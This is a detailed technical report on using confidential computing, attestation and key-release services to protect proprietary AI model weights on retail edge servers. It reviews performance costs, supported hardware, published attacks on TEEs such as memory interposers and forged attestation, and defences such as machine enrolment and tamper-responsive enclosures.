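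When the server starts, the operator's software launches the confidential virtual machine, and the processor records a measurement of what it loaded. This follows the same principle as measured boot, except that the record comes from the processor. A program inside the virtual machine then creates a new public and private key pair. It requests attestation, which is signed evidence of what hardware and software are running, from the processor and the GPU, and has its public key included in that evidence.

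The virtual machine sends this evidence to a key service, which the model owner runs or has chosen. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the key service passes it to a verifier, which compares it with a list of approved measurements and can ask NVIDIA or Intel to confirm that its hardware is genuine. If everything matches, the virtual machine receives a token that it can exchange for the weight key. The key service encrypts the weight key with the virtual machine's public key before sending it over the shop's network, and only the virtual machine has the private key that decrypts it. The signed evidence includes the public key because an administrator could otherwise substitute their own and obtain the weight key.

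The virtual machine decrypts the model in its protected memory, encrypts it again and sends it to the GPU. The GPU decrypts it into its own protected region, and the assistant is then ready.

When a sales assistant types a question into a tablet, NVIDIA's design sends it through an approved gateway to the virtual machine. The virtual machine turns the question into tokens, encrypts them for the GPU, gets the answer back one token at a time and returns it to the tablet. If the tablet's encryption ends at the gateway, whoever runs the gateway can read the question. To prevent this, the tablet can instead check the virtual machine's attestation and encrypt the question so that only the virtual machine can decrypt it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats only this second method as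 keeping users' data from the service provider. A retailer that runs its own gateway may find the first method sufficient.

Attestation identifies a server's hardware and software but not its location. A stolen server plugged in elsewhere can produce the same evidence as it did in the shop, so the key service needs an up-to-date list of missing machines and should question any request from an unfamiliar network address. The evidence also does not show that the approved software is free of flaws, and an attacker who breaks into the inference program is inside the protected virtual machine.

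### Who controls what, and what stays hidden

In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, each party controls one part of the system and has no access to the other parties' secrets. The table adapts the four roles that matter most to a shop.

| Party | Controls | Should not be able to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights, the contents of the virtual machine, the conditions for releasing the key | The customer's systems, stored data and operational logs |
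| Data owner, here the retailer | Who may use the model, what goes in, where answers go, what the system logs and keeps | Unencrypted weights and their key |
| Site operator | The server, its firmware, storage, network and power, and the launch of the virtual machine | Unencrypted weights, their key, the virtual machine's memory |
| Key-release authority | The approved measurements, the verification rules, the record of each release | By default, administration of the server or the virtual machine |

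In a shop, the retailer is often both data owner and site operator. These roles don't conflict, but a conflict would arise if the retailer also ran the key service, because it could then approve its own virtual machine to copy the weights out. NVIDIA's design therefore has the model owner set the policy for the model's key. The key-release authority is still a weak point. NVIDIA lists a compromised administrator there among the threats the design does not stop, along with physical attack, side channels and a site operator who switches the machine off.

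The retailer also faces a risk, because the model owner supplies the contents of the virtual machine and a malicious version could record customers' questions. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, whose paper considers much the same parties, want everyone involved to be able to audit the source code of the program in the TEE. The program doesn't need to contain any secrets, because it only loads weights that arrive separately. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code and checks that the result is identical to the published program. NVIDIA reserves source review for high-assurance cases, and says the parties can usually agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code.

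For a retailer whose customers' words pass through the machine, Pattern Labs and Anthropic have the better argument, because a signature shows who made a program but not what it does with the data. Few retailers could review such code themselves, but they could ask for an independent audit of the exact version that the key service approves. They can also limit the damage with a firewall, since the virtual machine in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* needs outbound connections only to the attestation service, the key service and approved destinations. But the retailer can't read that encrypted traffic, so if the model owner runs the key service, the program could still send customer data to the owner without the retailer seeing it.

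Pattern Labs and Anthropic also compare three places for the key service. A cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud account can edit the rules to grant themselves access. Running the service on the model owner's machine removes that danger, but the owner must build it securely and check the evidence correctly. The third option is to run the service inside the TEE, so the key never leaves it. They read RAND's report as effectively requiring this option for models that need SL4 or SL5.

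Some TEEs have no persistent storage, so a key held only in protected memory is lost in a power cut, and the server can't decrypt the model file on its disk without outside help. A shop can fetch the key from a remote service whenever its server restarts, but this setup falls short of SL4 as Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret it, even without considering physical attack.

### A shop that is offline for three days

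A server that passes its check in the morning may be out of date or reported stolen by the afternoon. In September 2026 Microsoft proposed treating each release as a renewable lease that expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state, so the server must keep passing checks to keep the model. Fortanix, a security company whose software handles attestation and keys in NVIDIA's example design, says its system does something similar, revoking the key and stopping the model after any deviation from the verified state.

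Like measured boot, the processor's measurement covers only the launch, so a lease renewal doesn't detect an attacker who later exploits the inference program. Renewals are better at detecting a withdrawn software version, an outdated driver or a server listed as missing. The key service can't erase weights it has already unlocked, so the software in the virtual machine has to delete them when the lease runs out, using a clock that the site operator can't turn back.

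Microsoft doesn't say how long a lease should last, and for a shop the length matters a great deal. Let L be the length of the lease and r the time between renewals. When the connection fails, the last renewal may be up to r old, so the model is certain to keep running only for

L − r

while someone who deliberately cuts the connection can use it for as long as L. Now suppose a digger cuts a shop's cable at six on Friday evening and the repair takes until six on Monday evening, 72 hours later.

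| Lease | Renewed | Effect on the shop | Longest use after contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Every 10 minutes | Model stops by 6.30 p.m. on Friday and is off for about 71.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| 24 hours | Every 6 hours | Model stops on Saturday and is off for 48 to 54 hours | 24 hours |
| 4 days | Daily | Model runs throughout | 4 days |

The first row resembles Google's rule for Gemini, which shuts down after 30 minutes without contact. That suits a company server room with two internet connections, but a shop that lost its connection over a weekend would lose that weekend's trade. A four-day lease covers the outage, but it also gives a dishonest administrator four days with an isolated machine that still holds the model. A burglar gains much less from a long lease, because unplugging the server erases the weights and their key from its memory.

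For the same reason, a long key lease doesn't protect the shop from a power failure. If the power flickers on Saturday, the virtual machine restarts without a key, and it can't get another while the cable is cut. The model then stays off until Monday, however long the lease is. A battery for the server helps with short power failures. A backup mobile connection helps with both problems because the server can still fetch a key.

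A key service inside the shop would remove the dependence on the cable, but a thief could steal it along with the server. NVIDIA tells air-gapped sites to store the reference data for checking a GPU in advance, which allows the kind of local checks Microsoft recommends. This is practical in a guarded server room that is deliberately cut off. For a shop, it may be cheaper to keep an open-weight model on the disk for emergencies, since it needs no lease. The assistant may give weaker answers during a weekend outage, but staff can still use it.

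### What it costs in speed

Calculations inside a GPU run at almost normal speed in confidential mode. Delays occur when data or commands pass between the GPU and the rest of the server, so the slowdown is smallest when the GPU does a lot of work per exchange.

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) measured how much confidential computing slows inference on single H100 and H200 GPUs in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*. On the H100, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters produced 6.85% fewer tokens per second when it handled one request at a time. The 70-billion version, compressed to 4 bits, showed no measurable loss. On the newer H200, the losses were 8.84% for the smaller model and 2.29% for the larger one. However, the larger model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second on the H100 with or without confidential computing, less than half the six that Zhu and colleagues consider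 necessary for a smooth conversation. On a system fast enough to use, the same delays would take up a larger share of the time, so the percentage loss would be greater.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential-computing company Confidential.ai, tested the newer B200 in 2026 and traced the delays to the commands sent to the GPU. Each command took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 in normal mode. A version of vLLM, the inference program, sent about 185 commands for every step of an answer, so the roughly 12 extra microseconds per command added about 2.2 milliseconds per step, close to the 2.28 they measured. Because a step normally took 4.51 milliseconds, throughput fell by a third. Serving more requests at once spreads the same delay over more answers, and grouping the commands into one batch removes most of it.

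The performance loss depends heavily on the software. An unmodified version of SGLang, another inference program, lost 34% to 39% of its throughput on an 8-billion-parameter model. After patches that let the GPU keep working while results travel back, the loss in one set of tests was under 1%. Those tests used a 72-billion-parameter model, on which delays have less effect on throughput, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Asad and Grunseid also report that the patches cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as in normal mode. They put the performance loss for inference with well-configured software at 1% to 3%, in line with NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, which claims 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA and Asad and Grunseid's company both have a commercial interest in a low number.

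Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) report a less favourable result in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They work for Anonym, part of Mozilla, and rented a confidential H100 from Google Cloud. They give throughput drops of 17.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% for a 30-billion-parameter one, but they calculated these as a share of the slower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the drops are 15% and 17.5%.

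They also found that users waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token, but this is probably a poor guide to delays in a quiet shop. They sent the smaller model 10 requests a second, although the server never handled more than about 1.5 a second in their other tests, so most of the wait was time in a queue. Zhu and colleagues' measurement of the 8-billion-parameter model on the H100 is a better guide for a lightly loaded server. The first token took 29 milliseconds instead of 24, a difference nobody would notice.

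| Measurement | GPU and model | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, Llama 8B, one request at a time | 6.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100, Llama 70B at 4 bits, one request at a time | About 0% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200, the same two models | 8.8% and 2.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Mistral 7B, overloaded | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100, Qwen3 30B, overloaded | 17.5% |
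| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen3 8B, unpatched software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200, Qwen2.5 72B, patched, various request lengths | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |

*EnclaveX* (2026) tested an H200 and found the same general pattern, with a smaller penalty for longer inputs and larger batches. The usual shop instead gets short questions, one or two at a time, but it has spare capacity at that load, so even a 20% loss may not matter. A chain that expects busy periods can start with Wang and colleagues' advice to reserve 15% to 25% extra capacity, then test its own software with confidential computing on and off.

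Confidential mode slows a GPU more when it has to change models. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) swapped several language models in and out of one H100's memory. Normal mode achieved 45% to 70% more throughput, so confidential mode lost between 31% and 41%. Slower data transfer helps explain this. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data reached a confidential B200 at 3.5 GB per second, compared with 51.6 GB per second in normal mode. At those speeds, the shop's 35 GB assistant would take ten seconds to load instead of less than one. That is harmless once a morning but tiresome if the GPU has to alternate between the assistant and a speech model all day. A shop should buy a GPU that can hold all its models at the same time.

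### Which edge machines support it

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists four GPUs for confidential computing: the H100, H200, B200 and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* adds the newer Vera Rubin platform. Each also needs a server processor with TDX or SEV-SNP. The *Supported Platforms* list doesn't include NVIDIA's Jetson boards or gaming cards, so cameras, kiosks and shop PCs that rely on them can't use this protection. However, a small vision model may run fast enough on a supported processor without a GPU, in which case it can run entirely inside a confidential virtual machine.

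The H100, H200 and B200 are made for data centres and company server rooms. The RTX PRO 6000 plugs into an ordinary expansion slot, so it is the most plausible candidate for an edge site. NVIDIA validated it in a Dell XE7745 server with eight of the cards, two 64-core processors and 1.5 TB of memory, far more than a shop closet needs or could cool. A smaller server with a single card might work, but the buyer would need the supplier to confirm the exact combination. Even the validated machine uses a newer generation of AMD processor than those on NVIDIA's support lists.

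The RTX PRO 6000 also keeps the weights in separate memory chips on the circuit board, whereas the H100, H200 and B200 have their memory in the same sealed package as the GPU. Someone with the right equipment can more easily reach the connections to separate chips, so encrypting the memory would matter much more on this card. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists the card's 96 GB of memory but not whether that memory is encrypted. Descriptions of other cards don't settle the question. Asad and Grunseid write in their introduction that the weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but their detailed list of what the B200 encrypts covers only data transfers, commands and the links between GPUs. Unless NVIDIA confirms otherwise in writing, a model owner should assume that the weights are unencrypted in the card's memory.

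If one GPU in a server runs in confidential mode, NVIDIA requires the others to do so too, so a shop can't run the proprietary model on one card and its camera software on another in normal mode. The RTX PRO 6000 supports only one card per virtual machine, so the model must fit into 96 GB. At 4 bits per parameter, that is at most about 190 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the GPU's memory must also hold the conversation it is processing.

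Software requirements can also cause problems at a small site. According to NVIDIA's operations guide, older versions of QEMU, the program that runs the virtual machines, need a server with twice as much memory as the virtual machines can use. NVIDIA's own example design uses one of these older versions. NVIDIA's design for containers, which are packaged applications, lists Ubuntu 25.10 as its only host operating system. Canonical supports interim releases like this one for only nine months, and support for 25.10 ended in July 2026. The design for virtual machines also accepts Ubuntu 26.04, which has long-term support and is a safer choice for a machine that will sit in a closet for five years.

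### Putting only part of the model in a TEE

Most servers already in shops have no GPU with a confidential mode. The simplest alternative is to attach an ordinary GPU to a TEE on the main processor and try to stop other software from using the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider this not fully secure, because the data travels to the GPU unencrypted.

Researchers have proposed a more elaborate method that assumes the site operator controls the GPU completely. The model owner shuffles the order of the weights and gives the GPU only the shuffled version, while the TEE stores the secret order. At certain points in each request, the GPU passes data to the TEE, which rearranges it to match the shuffled weights and returns it. Before rearranging the data, the TEE adds random noise so that an observer can't work out the order by comparing the TEE's input and output.

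Suppose a is a list of numbers inside the model, m is the noise and W is a table of weights. Leaving out the shuffling, the GPU receives a + m and calculates

(a + m)W = aW + mW

The TEE then subtracts mW, which leaves the correct result aW. If m is new and random every time, the GPU's owner learns nothing from a + m. But computing mW takes as much work as the multiplication sent to the GPU. Designers therefore prepare a small number of noise lists in advance, along with their products with W, and mix the lists in random proportions to make m for each request. The TEE can then get mW by mixing the stored products in the same proportions.

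*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) shows that the protection fails when the trusted execution environment (TEE) makes its noise by mixing a few stored lists of numbers, because the noise can then vary in only a few directions. Suppose the TEE stores a single list, (1, 2), and the data is (4, 7). The TEE might add three times the list and send (7, 13), then later add five times the list and send (9, 17). Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 1 for both, as it does for the original data, so the noise has no effect on that calculation. Real systems use more lists and much longer ones, so attackers have to watch more requests, but they can still separate the noise from the data. They can also see the same data elsewhere on the GPU before the TEE shuffles it, which lets them recover the secret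 order and then the weights.

The attack took about six minutes to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model protected by a design called TransLinkGuard. At that rate, recovering all 32 layers one after another would take a little over three hours. The attack also scaled to models with 405 billion parameters.

Two other systems, Soter and TSQP, use stored noise to check that the GPU hasn't altered its results. They hide test inputs with known outputs among the real ones. Soter builds its tests from ten stored examples, and Saini and colleagues found that an attacker could tell the tests apart from real data. A dishonest operator could then process every test correctly and still tamper with the rest.

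The attacker needs control of the server's ordinary software and its GPU, which a site operator's administrator already has. The attacker doesn't have to open the case or break the TEE, which Saini and colleagues assumed was perfect. Generating new noise for every request would prevent the attack, but the TEE would then have to load the full weight tables and do the heavy multiplication itself, which the design was supposed to avoid. A model owner whose supplier offers partial protection should ask whether the system generates new noise each time or mixes it from stored lists, and refuse to send secret weights if it uses stored lists.

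## Testing confidential computing against someone who holds the machine

Keeping the whole model inside a TEE avoids the weaknesses of partial protection. But chip makers designed their TEEs to withstand an attacker who controls a server's software, and they don't promise protection against one who opens the case. A model owner who puts secret weights on a server in a shop is relying on confidential computing to replace the guarded building that chip makers assume is there.

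### What the makers exclude

NVIDIA says people with privileged access to the host, storage, network or data centre shouldn't be able to see the weights "through normal platform control". It lists "side channels, or physical attack" among the threats that the design doesn't stop. The design therefore doesn't protect against someone fitting a circuit under a memory module, which the server's owner can do but a remote hacker can't.

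On 28 October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of recent servers, and Intel and AMD both responded that day. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the work "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out fixes because "physical vector attacks are out of scope" for SEV-SNP. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

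Excluding physical attacks makes sense in a cloud. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, points out that one company there usually owns the hardware and runs the hypervisor. Customers trust that company not to tamper with the chips, while the TEE protects them from its software and administrators. On this view, the recent attacks confirm that the makers were right to leave physical attacks out. That is a fair description of the product, but in a shop customers would have to trust the retailer, or whoever has stolen the server.

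The exclusion also limits what an assessor can learn from a vulnerability scan. Intel doesn't plan to issue a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw, for either of the two interposer attacks that came before TEE.fail. A server can therefore have every update installed and pass a scan but still be vulnerable to both.

### How encrypted memory gives secrets away

A memory interposer is a small circuit that sits between a processor and its memory and observes or alters the traffic between them. A TEE encrypts that traffic, so the interposer picks up only encrypted data. On current servers, however, the result of the encryption depends on just three things:

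C = E_K(a, d)

Here d is the data, a is the address where the processor stores it, K is the encryption key and C is the encrypted data sent to memory. As long as K stays the same, writing the same data to the same address always produces the same C.

Suppose a protected program records whether each customer accepted an offer, and writes every answer to the same address. For four customers, an observer sees the encrypted values X, X, Y, X. They can tell that the first, second and fourth customers gave the same answer. If the observer was the second customer and accepted, they now know all four answers without breaking the encryption.

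Intel describes a larger-scale version of the same idea, in which an attacker builds a dictionary matching encrypted values to the data behind them. This works when there are few possible values. A program that signs messages often handles a secret number a few bits at a time, and four bits have only 16 possible values. An observer who has matched those 16 values to their encrypted forms can recognise each piece of the number as the program uses it. The secret number behind one signature is enough to calculate the signing key.

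Weights are harder to read in this way. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each holding 8 weights at 16 bits or 32 weights at 4 bits, so a dictionary of possible blocks would be too large to build. Other methods may get around this. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted data. Instead of reading the weights from memory, a thief may be able to read the key that decrypts the model file, which is much smaller.

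### What the 2025 attacks recovered

Researchers published three interposer attacks in the autumn of 2025. Two worked on DDR4 server memory, and the third, TEE.fail, worked on its successor, DDR5. SGX, which appears in the table, is an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
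| Protection attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| What the interposer does | Alters traffic | Listens | Listens |
| Software control needed | Privileged access | Control over the processor's cache | A modified operating system kernel |
| What it recovered | Access to protected memory | SGX attestation key | Intel attestation key; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

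Battering RAM makes two addresses refer to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address they control. Intel says this let the researchers read and write memory protected by SGX at will. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD acknowledges that confidentiality and integrity could be lost on its processors too, and again promises no fix. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack of this kind. Battering RAM got past those fixes because its interposer can behave normally while the server checks its memory at start-up.

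The WireTap attack only reads memory traffic. Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the team slowed this traffic down and extracted the attestation key in about 45 minutes.

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) matters most to anyone buying a server now. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and the team also attacked AMD's Zen 5. They describe building the equipment with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The team's interposer could watch only one of the many channels between processor and memory, so they changed the operating system kernel to steer the data they wanted onto that channel. The Intel machine they attacked still had Intel's "UpToDate" status, the highest level of trust its attestation offers.

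Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes and stresses that it needs a compromised kernel. The three minutes presumably don't include building the equipment and preparing the kernel.

In a well-run data centre, few people can meet both conditions, because the technician who handles the hardware has no administrator account. A thief with the server on a workbench meets both, and a dishonest site operator can do so without stealing it. Either can fit the interposer and start the machine with their own operating system from their own drive. The shop's disk encryption doesn't stop the attack, because the attestation key comes from secrets in the processor.

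### One stolen key can expose models held elsewhere

An interposer can expose the secrets that pass through the server it is attached to. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from a program running inside a confidential virtual machine. Those processors can hide encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but not from someone reading the signals on the wires. In a shop, the secrets at risk would include customers' questions and the private key that the virtual machine uses to receive the weight key.

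Extracting the attestation key does wider damage because it lets an attacker sign evidence for an unprotected machine. The key service checks the signature, finds the approved measurements and releases the weight key to a program that the attacker can read. With Intel's key, the team could sign any SGX or TDX report.

Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's GPU check by presenting genuine GPU evidence from a different computer as their own. They then ran a chatbot interface and a programming tool that users would have believed were inside a TEE. Both relied on Dstack, a toolkit for running packaged applications under TDX. A key service should therefore check that the processor and GPU evidence come from the same machine, although a forged processor report makes that check unreliable too.

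Suppose a model owner runs a small model in shops and keeps its best model in its own data centre, and one service releases the decryption keys for both. An attacker who has never visited a shop could buy a second-hand server with a suitable processor, extract its attestation key and sign a report falsely stating that the server runs the software approved for the best model. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, it sends the attacker that model's key. The attacker still needs the encrypted model file, but owners who rely on key release may guard that file loosely because it is useless without the key. An attack on a machine elsewhere can therefore help expose the weights of a model kept only in the data centre.

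A shared key makes this worse. In the Secret blockchain network, all the validators, the computers that process transactions, hold the same master key. The team took a private key from one validator and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. A retailer that encrypts recordings from every shop with one key would run the same risk. Separate keys for each shop would limit the loss of recordings, but they wouldn't protect the model's owner, because each shop holds a complete copy of the weights.

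Chuang and colleagues claim that TEE.fail took attestation keys from Intel and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine. They do not claim to have taken AMD's attestation keys, although some reports say the attack did. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a separate, software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

### The case that confidential computing cannot replace a building

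Anyone who gets hold of a server can put hardware inside it and run their own software on it. Researchers have shown that this is enough to extract secrets from current processors, and the manufacturers don't plan to fix the weakness. Model owners therefore can't rely on confidential computing to protect a server in an insecure place such as a shop, and still need to keep it in a secure building.

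Supporters can rightly reply that most people who might copy the weights never touch the hardware. Confidential computing still hinders the retailer's IT staff, an outside vendor with a login and a hacker who has taken over the operating system. This is the best reason to use it at a site that can't guard its server. But the protection depends on the processor, because researchers also broke TEEs in 2026 without opening a case.

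One attack, Fabricked, exploits the motherboard firmware of AMD servers. According to Tom's Hardware, that firmware should lock the settings that control how memory traffic moves around the chip, but malicious firmware can skip two of the locking steps. The host can then read a confidential virtual machine's memory and forge attestation reports. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted, so the attack defeats a protection that AMD promises.

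TDXRay, which targets Intel's TDX, also runs entirely in software on the host. It traces which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses, down to single cache lines, the small blocks in which a processor moves data. In November 2025 its developers warned Intel and major companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private inference, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD said the techniques fell within the known side channels that SEV-SNP doesn't cover, and advised programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data.

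A model owner can respond to such attacks by narrowing the list of processors and firmware versions that its key service accepts. This helps against flaws that the maker has fixed or that affect only one processor generation, but not against interposers, which affect almost every server TEE on sale.

Separating the people with keys to the site from the server's administrators also helps against interposers, as long as the separation holds, because the attack needs both physical access and control of the kernel. A cleaner might be able to fit an interposer but wouldn't control the kernel, which a remote administrator does. Verified start-up supports this separation by refusing to boot a kernel from the cleaner's USB stick, but someone who has taken the server home has time to work around that protection.

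Interposer attacks take skill and time, but they will probably require less experience over the five years that a shop keeps its server. Chuang and colleagues had to work out how an Intel server spreads data across its memory modules, which few burglars could do. However, the equipment is cheap, later attackers can start from the published research, and a thief can practise first on another machine of the same model.

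In the example of a 2,000-shop chain with two intrusions a year, the server's defences could fail in no more than one intrusion out of 200. If confidential computing always holds against ordinary thieves and always fails against prepared teams, the chain stays within that limit only if prepared teams make up no more than one in 200 intruders, or one every hundred years. That is plausible if the model is cheap to replace. It is less plausible if the model cost $78 million to train, because a prepared team could spend a thousand times the price of the equipment and still gain far more than it spent.

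### Tying keys to known machines

A model owner can set its key service to release keys only to processors on its own list, instead of trusting every genuine processor. Each processor has a unique identifier that appears in its attestation evidence or in the maker's certificate for it. The list blocks an attacker who has stolen the attestation key from a second-hand server. The attacker can use that key to forge a report, but the maker's certificate ties the key to the server's identifier, which isn't on the list.

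Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects that use TEEs moved towards such lists or towards evidence that a machine is in a secure cloud facility. Chip makers, a cloud provider and independent researchers have designed ways to prove this, with names such as proof of cloud.

| Method | What the key service checks | Who can vouch for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A signing key that AMD issues for a particular cloud provider | Cloud providers registered with AMD |
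| Google's registry | Whether Google lists the processor's identifier as its own | Google, for TDX machines |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner's signature over the platform's identifier | Any owner of SGX or TDX machines |
| TEE Anchor | An organisation's signature over the processor's identifier | Any organisation, for Intel, AMD and Arm TEEs |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | Whether the TEE and a TPM certified by the provider report matching evidence | A provider that gives access to its TPMs |

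TEE Anchor is the easiest for a company outside the cloud business to adopt. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026), who works at the Japanese company Acompany, had an organisation issue a certificate for each of its processors. The key service compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation evidence. This extra check took about 5 milliseconds on a TDX machine. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate itself, without waiting for Intel or AMD to act, so a chain could cut off a missing server the same morning.

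Data Center Execution Assurance checks evidence from a TPM as well as the virtual machine's own. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the blockchain company Flashbots, describes the design. It addresses an attacker who runs the virtual machine at home but forwards every TPM request to an honest server in a cloud. The virtual machine must include a fingerprint of the TPM's signing key in its own evidence, and the key service compares the start-up measurements from both. If the evidence comes from different machines, the fingerprints or measurements don't match. The team built the system on Google Cloud with Intel processors, and it also depends on Google vouching for its TPMs. Sakurai considers that dependence a weakness because the TPM has flaws of its own. A TPM reading takes 300 to 550 milliseconds, which a shop that fetches a key once a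 day would hardly notice.

Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements as the likely standard for proving who owns a machine. The endorsements are vulnerable when a provider sells or retires a server. The provider has to reset the server's identity or cancel the endorsement, otherwise the buyer gets a machine that still appears to be in the data centre. A retail chain that enrols its shop servers would have to do the same each time it sends one for repair or resale.

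Anyone can already look up a processor's identifier in Google's registry to see whether the machine belongs to Google, and Flashbots has built this lookup into its checking software. For other providers, the Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of hardware in legitimate clouds. iExec's promotional page *Proof of Cloud* describes members inspecting machines in professional data centres with biometric locks and armed guards before several of them sign each entry. Such a registry is only as reliable as the inspections behind it, so a model owner should ask who visited the site and when.

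None of these methods makes a shop safe. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the provider's facility is physically trustworthy, because a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. Sakurai excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's enrolled machines and makes the organisation responsible for keeping them out. At the edge, the thief is holding an enrolled machine, and its valid certificate shows only that it belongs to the retailer.

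Enrolment still helps in a shop because it limits what one theft can expose. The model owner can tie each server to the single model it should run, so a forged report from a shop's machine can't unlock the best model in the data centre. The model owner should keep the list of enrolled servers itself, since a retailer that controls the list could enrol a server in its own workshop. The shop's model remains exposed until someone reports the theft and the key service stops trusting that machine.

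### Enclosures that destroy the key

The attacker has to open the server to fit an interposer, so a case that responds to tampering could stop the attack before it starts. Card payment terminals already erase their keys when someone opens them, and a small battery keeps their sensors working when the power is off. Many shops therefore have better physical protection for their card readers than for their on-site servers.

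Protecting a GPU server in the same way is harder. A tamper alarm can't erase the attestation secret, because the manufacturer built that secret into the processor. The enclosure would need to hold a separate secret that the key service also requires before it releases the weights, and destroy that secret when someone opens the case. It would also have to surround the processor, memory and GPU, because otherwise an attacker could leave the secret undisturbed and work on the rest of the machine.

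The enclosure must also let out heat. A sealed box suits a card reader, but a machine like the Gemini server needs strong airflow, and every air opening is a possible way in for a probe. Technicians would also need to enrol the server again each time they replaced failed memory or fans. A false alarm would stop the model until someone enrolled the server again.

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests a less demanding arrangement, in which an outside body certifies the site and sensors detect physical access to the machines. It gives Apple as an example. That could work in a company's server room, where somebody can respond to the sensors. In an unattended closet, a sensor is of little use unless it triggers the destruction of a key. No published test shows how well an enclosure that does this would protect a GPU server from a prepared attacker,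 so a buyer should ask for results from an independent laboratory before paying for one.

A cheaper measure is for the key service to withhold the key after any unexplained restart until someone has checked the seals and the inside of the case. Memory modules normally can't be swapped in a running server, so fitting an interposer forces a restart, which erases the weights and means the server must request its key again. The check delays the shop after each power cut, and a patient attacker may wait for a real power cut. The site operator could also lie about what the check found, so the model owner might want dated photographs or its own technician.

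### Stronger memory encryption

Intel sold a better design before the current one. In its SGX processors for personal computers, the encryption also used a value n that changed with every write:

C = E_K(a, n, d)

The same data at the same address then looks different each time, which makes a dictionary useless. That version protected at most 512 MB of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, while Intel wanted up to 1 TB for servers. The processor has to store and protect all the changing values, so its work grows with the amount of memory. Intel dropped the feature and later discontinued the consumer version of SGX, partly for performance reasons.

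Three properties matter, and current servers have them to different degrees.

| Property | Attack it would stop | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted data changes with every write | Listening, as in WireTap and TEE.fail | Intel's discontinued SGX for personal computers |
| Detects altered data (integrity) | Simple address tricks, as in Battering RAM | TDX on recent Xeon processors |
| Detects old data put back (freshness) | A more advanced interposer that records and replays everything | The same discontinued SGX; research designs |

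Intel recommends the integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors against attacks like Battering RAM. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the Battering RAM team agreed that TDX's integrity check resists simple versions of their attack, but said an interposer that replays both the data and its 28-bit check code could in theory defeat it. Such an interposer would be much harder to build. The integrity mode does not stop an attacker who only reads memory traffic, and Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel's attestation key from a fifth-generation Xeon. Asad and Grunseid state that the hardware detects old contents put back into memory, which should therefore reassure an owner worried about the operator's software more than one worried about a thief.

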